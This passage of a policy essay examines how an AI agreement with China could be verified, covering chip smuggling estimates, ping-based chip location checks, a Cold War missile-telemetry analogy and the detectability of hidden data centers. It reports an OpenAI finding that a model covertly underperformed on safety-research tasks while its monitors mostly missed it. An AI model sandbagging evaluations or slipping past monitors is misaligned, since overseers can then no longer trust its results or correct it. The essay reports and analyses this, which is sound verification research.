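Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

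Epoch combined two methods. For the first, it added up the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's missing chips and an alleged scheme involving Super Micro employees accounted for almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then divided by the share of smuggling that it estimated had come to light, about 25 percent, which it based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

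For the second method, Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, it estimated 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. For the same proven cases, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. Epoch considered both rates plausible, although a note in the same study gives the upper limit as 60 percent. Epoch also averaged the results of two methods, which made the final range narrower than either method's own range. That narrowing is reasonable when the errors are independent, but both methods rely on much of the same journalism and may count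 some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

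These ranges would make a chip balance for China very imprecise. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the low and high estimates of smuggling gives a total of between 1.5 and 2.8 million, even if the 1.2 million is exactly right. The 10 percent error assumed in the invented example was therefore optimistic.

Outsiders can sometimes detect smuggling without a total. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. An analyst with sales figures and satellite images could have noticed that the buyer had no data center able to run them. Visiting the buyer might have been less informative. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that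 prosecutors allege the smugglers used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits.

### What export licenses reveal

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has repeatedly changed which chips it allows. In December 2025 it decided to allow sales of the H200. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. He had no official count, which suggests that little of the licensing record is public.

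A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should give the US government a fuller record of where AI chips go. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. The rule also requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, wherever the data center is.

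That last requirement covers foreign companies' use of chips, which a national chip balance would miss. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model, those chips would still be counted as Malaysian. An AI agreement would have to specify whether a party is responsible for the chips on its territory or for those its companies use.

### Checking where a chip is

The measures under debate in Washington would go further and have chips or their owners report where the chips are. Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of check: on-site inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software, and methods that locate the chip electronically. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspection and one electronic method, ping-based verification, met all four criteria.

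In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have a poor connection. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another computer answer from the right place. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and on-site inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. CSET still recommended inspections as a follow-up.

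The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have some way of revealing illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, company statements or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing.

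Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for only "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for. She also considers the deadline of one year after enactment too late. In early December, supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defense act. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had just endorsed adding a group of bills restricting chip sales to China to the same package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

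All these checks are cooperative measures, whereas a foreign government can read Nvidia's accounts and Malaysia's trade statistics without asking anyone. A ping works only if the chipmaker has built in the necessary software and security and the owner keeps the chip connected. An inspector needs the owner to allow access. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining pings with a central registry of chips, which would also supply the serial numbers needed for the balance. An American law could require this of Nvidia but not of Huawei.

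### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they give three reasons. First, a state could probably hide groups of 5,000 H100s, since each group needs only about 6 megawatts, and train a model across many of them. Second, chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to purposes other than AI, and some non-AI data centers run secret government networks that no state would want inspectors to see. Third, only a few companies make advanced chips, in fewer than 20 fabs.

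The first two reasons apply equally to Chinese and American chips. The third becomes weaker for an outside observer as China makes more of its own chips, because a domestic chip bought in place of a foreign one doesn't appear in customs records or Nvidia's accounts. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) observes that permission to buy the H200 doesn't seem to have slowed this shift.

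Public figures on Chinese chip production are poor. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), while American officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Neither figure is a count of chips produced. Huawei now claims that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but it relies on its own data and concedes that market shares are hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). In September 2026 it brought forward its schedule for new chips but admitted that it couldn't meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

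An analyst could try to estimate output from the factories themselves:

Working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work

Satellite images can show a fab, and export records can show which foreign machines it bought, but neither can show what share of its chips work. In an invented example, 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each would produce 180,000 working chips if 30 percent worked and 360,000 if 60 percent did. The supply of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used to provide another limit, since a chip without HBM is little use for large models. That limit has weakened too, because Huawei is now shipping its own HBM and has not named the supplier, according to Downing.

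Scher and Thiergart's plan includes monitoring the fabs themselves rather than relying on outsiders to track chips from a distance, and they recommend watching data center construction as well. If China admitted monitors, its growing production would add only a few large factories to monitor, and tracking chips would remain easier than searching the country for small data centers. If China refused, other governments could still count many of the chips Chinese companies bought abroad, but they would have to estimate the faster-growing domestic supply from wafer capacity, Huawei's statements and whatever their intelligence agencies could learn.

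## Is there an AI counterpart to missile telemetry?

Even a perfect count of a country's AI chips would show only how much computing it could do, not how capable its models were. American analysts had a similar problem with Soviet missiles, because photographs showed the number of launchers but little about how well the missiles would perform. They learned much of the rest from telemetry, the data that missiles radioed during test flights.

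### What telemetry added to pictures

A test missile of the 1970s usually sent 40 to 60 channels of data, each with a different measurement, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency, lists the questions analysts wanted to answer, including how much weight a missile could lift, how far it could fly, how accurate it was and what was going wrong in its development. From the late 1960s the agency had a receiving system on Shemya, an Aleutian island near Kamchatka.

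The signals came without labels. Analysts first had to confirm that a signal was telemetry and connect it to a particular test. Then they had to work out which channel carried which measurement and how the missile's makers had coded the numbers. Once they had done this, they could calculate a missile's mass in flight from two formulas:

Thrust = fuel burned per second × exhaust speed

Mass = thrust ÷ acceleration

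Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile's last stage burns 10 kilograms of fuel per second and expels it at 3,000 meters per second, producing 30,000 newtons of thrust. If the missile's own instruments show that this thrust accelerates it by 15 meters per second every second, its mass at that moment is 2,000 kilograms. Subtracting the mass of the nearly empty stage gives roughly the throw-weight. A radar can measure acceleration from outside, but the calculation also needs the thrust. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) quotes an official as saying that without the fuel-flow data, the United States would have difficulty calculating a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight.

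Telemetry also showed how many times a missile maneuvered to release a warhead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. Analysts could use that count to estimate the maximum number of warheads the missile could carry.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 made these measurements legally important. It allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. A modified missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent. Satellites could help measure length and diameter, but not launch weight or throw-weight.

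### The rule against encryption

The Soviet Union began encoding some of its telemetry channels in the mid-1970s. According to Robinson, the encoding stopped for a time after the United States raised it in the SCC, but resumed in 1978. American negotiators wanted SALT II to include a rule against it, but for several years their government forbade them to mention telemetry because doing so would have revealed something about what the United States could intercept. They argued about "deliberate concealment measures" in general until a Soviet negotiator used the word "telemetry".

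In December 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the encryption used in a test on 29 July would impede verification if the Soviets repeated it. By citing a date, Vance could identify the practice without listing the signals that American stations could read. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. But this was not a written commitment, and the treaty does not mention the July test.

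The treaty let each side transmit its test data however it liked, including in code, except when denying the data "impedes verification". It didn't say which data were needed for verification, so the side conducting the test decided. *SALT Shakers*, a press article from the period, explains that both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities.

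The Soviets had a reasonable argument for encoding some channels. The treaty did not limit accuracy, for example, so verifying it did not require data on accuracy. But an American official asked how the United States could be sure that a coded channel contained nothing relevant. American officials disagreed about how much they needed the data. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reported that some thought Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, had exaggerated their importance and made a treaty less likely.

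Soviet encryption increased sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the talks, suspected that this was because the United States had made clear it would not ratify SALT II. In January 1984 the White House (1984) declared the encryption a violation. The encryption was most extensive on the SS-25, which the Soviets called a permitted modernization of an older missile, the SS-13. The United States said the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, ten times the permitted change. The White House thought the SS-25 broke a separate rule on warhead weight even if it was not a new type, but had data from only one test to support that finding.

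The Americans raised the encryption at the SCC. Gertz (1985) reports in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* that the Soviet commissioner denied concealing data and added that neither side was strictly bound by an unratified treaty. The Soviets then asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up. The question was fair because the treaty banned only encryption that impeded verification, and only the Americans knew what they were missing. The United States refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits of its equipment, the danger Graybeal had warned of in 1979. Complaints about covers over silos had carried no such risk, because they revealed only that the complaining side had photographed the silos. In February 1985 the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) found that the encryption was continuing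 despite American requests for corrective action.

### START's exchange of test data

The START treaty of 1991 avoided such disputes by requiring each side to broadcast all the measurements its missiles made during test flights. With a few exceptions, it banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying the data. Neither side had to explain which measurements it needed. Both had good reason to want the data because the treaty capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 metric tons, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*.

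The two sides also agreed to exchange recordings. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an American legal commentary, describes what the testing side had to hand over within about two months of a flight:

- tapes of all the data that the missile broadcast
- the information needed to read the tapes, such as the layout of the data and the method of encoding
- an acceleration profile for each stage of the missile, which helped the other side calculate throw-weight.

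The exceptions were narrow. For instance, each side could encrypt some data on two flights a year of one existing missile type, but never data about how the stages worked. A warhead could also record its measurements on board during reentry, when hot gas around it blocks radio signals. That exception might have been open to abuse, since Robinson had reported in 1979 that the Soviets were developing a capsule that would parachute tapes to the ground, where only they could collect them. START required a side that recovered such tapes to hand over copies. Where possible, the warhead also had to broadcast before and after the blackout, and the other side could use those broadcasts to check that the tapes were authentic.

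Neither side could publish the other's data without the other side's agreement, according to the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*. Each government therefore learned a good deal about the other's missiles from the exchange without revealing it to the public or third countries.

New START, signed in 2010, reduced the exchange of telemetry to an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. Russia had argued that a full exchange was unfair because it was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need the data to verify the new treaty, which had no limit on throw-weight. The value of telemetry as evidence depended on what the treaty limited.

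### Testing a released model

The closest AI counterpart to missile telemetry is a model that its developer has released. A foreign government can give the model thousands of problems and count how many it solves. The government can also publish the results, since they don't depend on a secret listening post.

Most leading American models run on the developer's or a partner's chips, and users reach them over the internet. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese.

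Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and often express the difference as a lag in months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. The estimates are compatible because they cover different skills and Epoch made its estimate seven weeks earlier.

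A few months make a considerable difference at the present pace. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader would manage tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind, about a quarter as long.

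Governments run such tests too. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model tested solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. Those models are now out of date, but the evaluation shows that one government can measure another country's models without that country's help. The Commerce Department was not a neutral judge, because it also promotes American AI and restricts chip sales to China. But DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so a skeptic could repeat the tests.

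A model may have an ability and still score low on a test of it, because the score depends partly on the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the test makers' results, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Results also depend on the amount of computing used. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A tester who asked one copy of the model a few questions would probably not have predicted that result.

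Developers may also restrict the abilities that worry other governments most. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so an outside tester making those requests would have measured the weaker model.

### What weights and technical reports add

A tester who downloads a model's weights can run it privately without the developer's safeguards, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and see what it does with a lot of computing power. The files also show the model's exact size and structure, but not how long the developer trained it or on what data.

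Technical reports sometimes fill that gap. An analyst can estimate a model's training compute from two figures:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers in the model, and the tokens are the pieces of text it trained on, each usually a word or part of one. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Some models use only part of the network for any one token, and then only the parameters in that part count.

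DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that the main stage of training took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in the 8-bit format. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives an average of about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or 17 percent of that peak. This is a little low but believable, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another.

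But DeepSeek supplied most of those figures itself. Outsiders can check the number of parameters against the weights, but they have only the company's word for the number of tokens and chip-hours. The total also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as the report acknowledges. Many developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

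Estimates of compute based on a site's power don't require a developer's report, but they are less precise. No estimate of compute translates directly into ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate is for running models rather than training them, but it shows how quickly an old link between compute and ability can become misleading.

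### Models that stay inside the company

Telemetry is a poor analogy for a model that its developer has not released. Soviet engineers had to fly a long-range missile to learn whether it worked, and American radars and receivers could follow the flight. A developer can train, test and use a model inside its own data centers. The results travel over the company's network, and other governments have no equivalent of the station at Shemya from which to record them. A satellite image might show that the data center is running, but not whether the chips are training a model or serving users, or what the model can do.

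The leading laboratories hold back strong models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing its hacking ability, and did not launch a model of the same class for general use until June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that the restricted model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A rival government that tested only public models that spring would have missed this advance, which was as large as the lag Epoch later found between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity.

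A more striking example came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Other governments could not have learned of these abilities by testing public models.

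Raschka's figure of three months therefore compares only what the two countries' companies have released. The real lag could be longer if American laboratories hold back more than Chinese ones, or shorter if they hold back less, and tests of public models can't show which is the case.

### What an agreed exchange could contain

One solution, modeled on START, is for the parties to hand over test data themselves. No such exchange exists for AI. The right-hand column of this table is hypothetical.

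| START | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Tapes of the data broadcast in a test flight | Scores and full transcripts from an agreed set of tests |
| Information needed to read the tapes | The instructions, tools and computing given to the model |
| Acceleration profile for each stage | Training compute, model size and amount of training data |
| Broadcasts that helped check the tapes | Repeat tests that the other party chooses |
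| Ban on publishing the other side's data | Ban on publishing the other party's results |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies three difficulties in checking another country's evaluations. One is confirming that the model under test is the right one, since a party could submit a weaker model, much as it could fly a missile with only part of its fuel. Another is security, since the developer would not want to reveal its weights and the tester would not want to reveal its questions in advance.

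Scher and Thiergart suggest that trusted execution environments could help with both. These are protected areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved and keep each party's data hidden from the other. The parties could also use them to confirm that the weights under test match the ones the developer trained or is using. However, existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government.

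The third difficulty is that the tests may not measure the abilities that matter, even when everyone is honest. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items when they were presented as safety research, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI had not asked the model to underperform, and its monitors mostly missed it. A government that wanted to hide an ability might be able to train a model to underperform on the agreed tests.

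The exchange could also seem unfair, a complaint Russia made about sharing telemetry. The party with the better models would reveal more, and the results might show its rival which abilities were achievable. Having each party share results for the same number of models, as New START did with telemetry from missile launches, would only partly answer this objection.

Such an exchange would be a cooperative measure, so it would not provide independent evidence. START's tape exchange was cooperative too, but the receiving side could usually detect the launch, track the missile by radar and compare the tapes with its own recording of the broadcast. It would notice if the tapes for a flight never arrived. In an AI exchange, the other parties might not know a model existed unless its developer declared it.

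They would get one independent check if the developer later released a model. If the model performed much better than anything the developer had declared, they could ask when it was trained and why it was missing from the exchange. By then the developer might have been using the model for months, and this check would miss any model the developer never released.

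## Could a large AI project be hidden?

Researchers using public sources have located a little under half of the world's AI compute, and most of its owners weren't trying to hide it. A state that left a site out of its declarations would take more care to conceal it, so the share found so far is a poor guide to the chance of finding a secret site. Most experts on AI agreements expect satellites to help find the largest sites but miss many smaller ones.

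### How much AI compute researchers have located

Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in use, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its September estimate was 44 percent. Epoch compares the capacity of the sites it has studied with a world total based on chip sales, so an error in either figure affects the result.

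Press reports disagree about what an older figure of 15 percent means. When the database opened in November 2025, Epoch AI had studied 13 large American sites. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered, which Epoch rounded to 15 percent. 404 Media correctly reported this as the share Epoch was tracking. TechSpot described it as a "hidden subset", which would mean that researchers had found the other 85 percent. An older dataset also suggests open researchers had found only a small share by then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its list covered 10 to 20 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025.

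The share Epoch has located roughly tripled in about a year, probably in large part because Epoch studied many more sites. The 54 percent it has not located is not hidden in the sense that would matter to an AI agreement, because Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, has done most of its work in the United States and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It also warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

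Researchers know more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips is five times the number in Colossus.

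### What experts expect satellites and sensors to find

In an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) were hopeful about remote sensing. They thought commercial satellites could pick out specialized cooling units. They also argued, from general reasoning about heat, that infrared images could reveal a large site even if its owner had hidden it from ordinary cameras, because so much heat is hard to mask. They acknowledged that a state might defeat both methods by building underground.

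In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful. They accepted that an AI site's cooling equipment might look different from an ordinary data center's, but expected a determined state to hide the difference fairly easily. They also doubted that electricity use would expose a site with 5,000 H100s.

Two later studies give outside observation a supporting role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six main ways to check an agreement and lists satellite images among the "less robust" supplements. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can use satellites and intelligence to learn the "broad shape" of another's investment in compute and electricity, but they don't think it could reliably learn what the computers are doing.

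There is less evidence about detecting underground sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, including these four. Only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical sensing, which uses instruments to pick up vibrations, sounds or magnetic disturbances. Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that small sites would be as hard to detect this way as by satellite, and note that an owner could suppress the signals. They did not study the method in detail, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a data center.

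The best public evidence on underground construction comes from Iran. Defense One (2021) described how analysts followed work on a hall for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, deep inside a mountain at Natanz. Satellites could not image the hall, so the analysts used software to track the construction workers at the site. They estimated that Iran was perhaps 18 to 24 months from finishing it. But the hall was just south of a nuclear complex that analysts had watched for years, so they already knew where to look.

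None of the four studies treats satellites as sufficient, and all recommend also using whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a site it suspects. The studies disagree mainly about how well a state could conceal a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position. Their 10-megawatt figure, or roughly 10,000 H100s, applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. They do not rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately hidden, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the open literature shows.

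### What they would add

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking AI chips. They also expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well, and neither needs new technology.

Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six main methods. The other three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and will need years of development before they can resist a determined state. The methods that rely on people could be used sooner, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A state can also prevent its employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face interviews for that reason, but the state would have to allow the interviews.

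Harack and colleagues propose adding monitoring hardware to data centers and analyzing the results in a separate data center that both sides have checked. They judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. The monitoring hardware would cover only sites the parties knew about, so it would not replace a search for undeclared ones.

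Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose that satellites, chip records and whistleblowers would each find a particular site half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5 percent

In practice, the three detection methods would not be fully independent. A small site needs less construction, fewer chips and fewer people, so it is harder to detect with any of them.

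The most confident estimate of what a thorough search could achieve comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a proposal for a US–China agreement in July 2026. It estimated, with an 80 percent interval, that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before the agreement began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this range. In the article itself, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

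Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the proposal, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly with customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. That is much better than outsiders have managed so far. The million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for would be about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the share the proposal allows for. The gap could shrink if both governments opened their suppliers' records, but that is a cooperative measure.

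A small share of a large stock of compute can also be a lot of compute. According to the same reader's comment, the group's median estimate for the secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has today. The estimate is for a future year when the world has far more compute, and it does not account for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

### Why a large site is easier to find

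Larger sites are harder to hide because they need more land, more cooling equipment and a bigger electrical connection. They also take longer to build, so satellites have more chances to photograph them before the roof goes on. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that training a model with 10^27 FLOP at one site in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes use. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power on average, all of them in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking.

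Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Parshall expects satellites to find sites above about 10 megawatts, but he doesn't show that they would also find concealed sites of that size.

Electric utilities have found much smaller loads on their own networks. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates they had some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent out with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to locate the illegal loads. It eventually reduced annual theft by more than 80 percent. A 10-megawatt data center uses several hundred times as much power as one of those sites.

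This is good evidence of what a government could find in its own country. BC Hydro owned the network and could install instruments wherever it liked. A state running a secret project could order its utility to give other governments false readings.

The number of workers matters too. Construction crews, technicians, guards and suppliers all learn something about a site. If each person has the same independent chance p of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is:

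1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person involved independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project, an invented figure, the chance of at least one report would be 22 percent with 50 people and 92 percent with 500. Real workers are not independent, because the state would choose loyal ones and most of them would not know what the site was for. But the calculation shows why Baker and colleagues care so much about the number of accomplices.

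None of these advantages apply to small sites, which fit in ordinary buildings, employ few people and rarely get into the news. There are also far more buildings to check. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of distributed training, in which separate sites share the work, has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes countering larger runs with chip tracking, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios a search for small sites in the United States would take roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the federal workplace safety agency carries out now. A government could manage that at home, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting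 foreign inspectors do it.

### Secret nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors have looked for undeclared sites for decades, and their success has depended heavily on their powers. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, mainly inspected what governments declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research center at Tuwaitha while Iraq secretly worked to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings there. The program employed thousands of people and had large buildings that used a lot of electricity, but other governments learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

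The failure in Iraq led to stronger rules. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports much more about its nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to places it has not declared. No state is known to have secretly built a bomb while the protocol applied to it. This is encouraging, but there could have been attempts that nobody discovered. Each state also chooses whether to accept the protocol, and North Korea never has.

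Better analysis helped even before the protocol. In 1992 IAEA chemists examined samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs then showed two places where it might have hidden the waste, but North Korea refused to let inspectors see either site. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which their intelligence agencies had found before it began to operate.

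Other sites escaped notice for longer. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but outside analysts hadn't recognized it as an enrichment plant. That failure is especially relevant to AI because computer servers, like centrifuges, can fit inside an existing building.

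The INF Treaty's inspection system, one of the strongest of the Cold War, also missed some missiles. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Moscow had supplied them before the treaty was signed and had not told the Americans.

Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can analyze them long afterwards. AI chips leave no such trace of what they computed, so an inspector who arrived after the owner had removed the chips might find only an empty room and an unusually powerful cooling system.

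### Would a discovery come early enough?

Wasil and colleagues say that ideal verification would give "early" warning, before the violator had gained a meaningful advantage in AI. For a new site, the time available is roughly:

Warning time = construction time + training time − time until discovery

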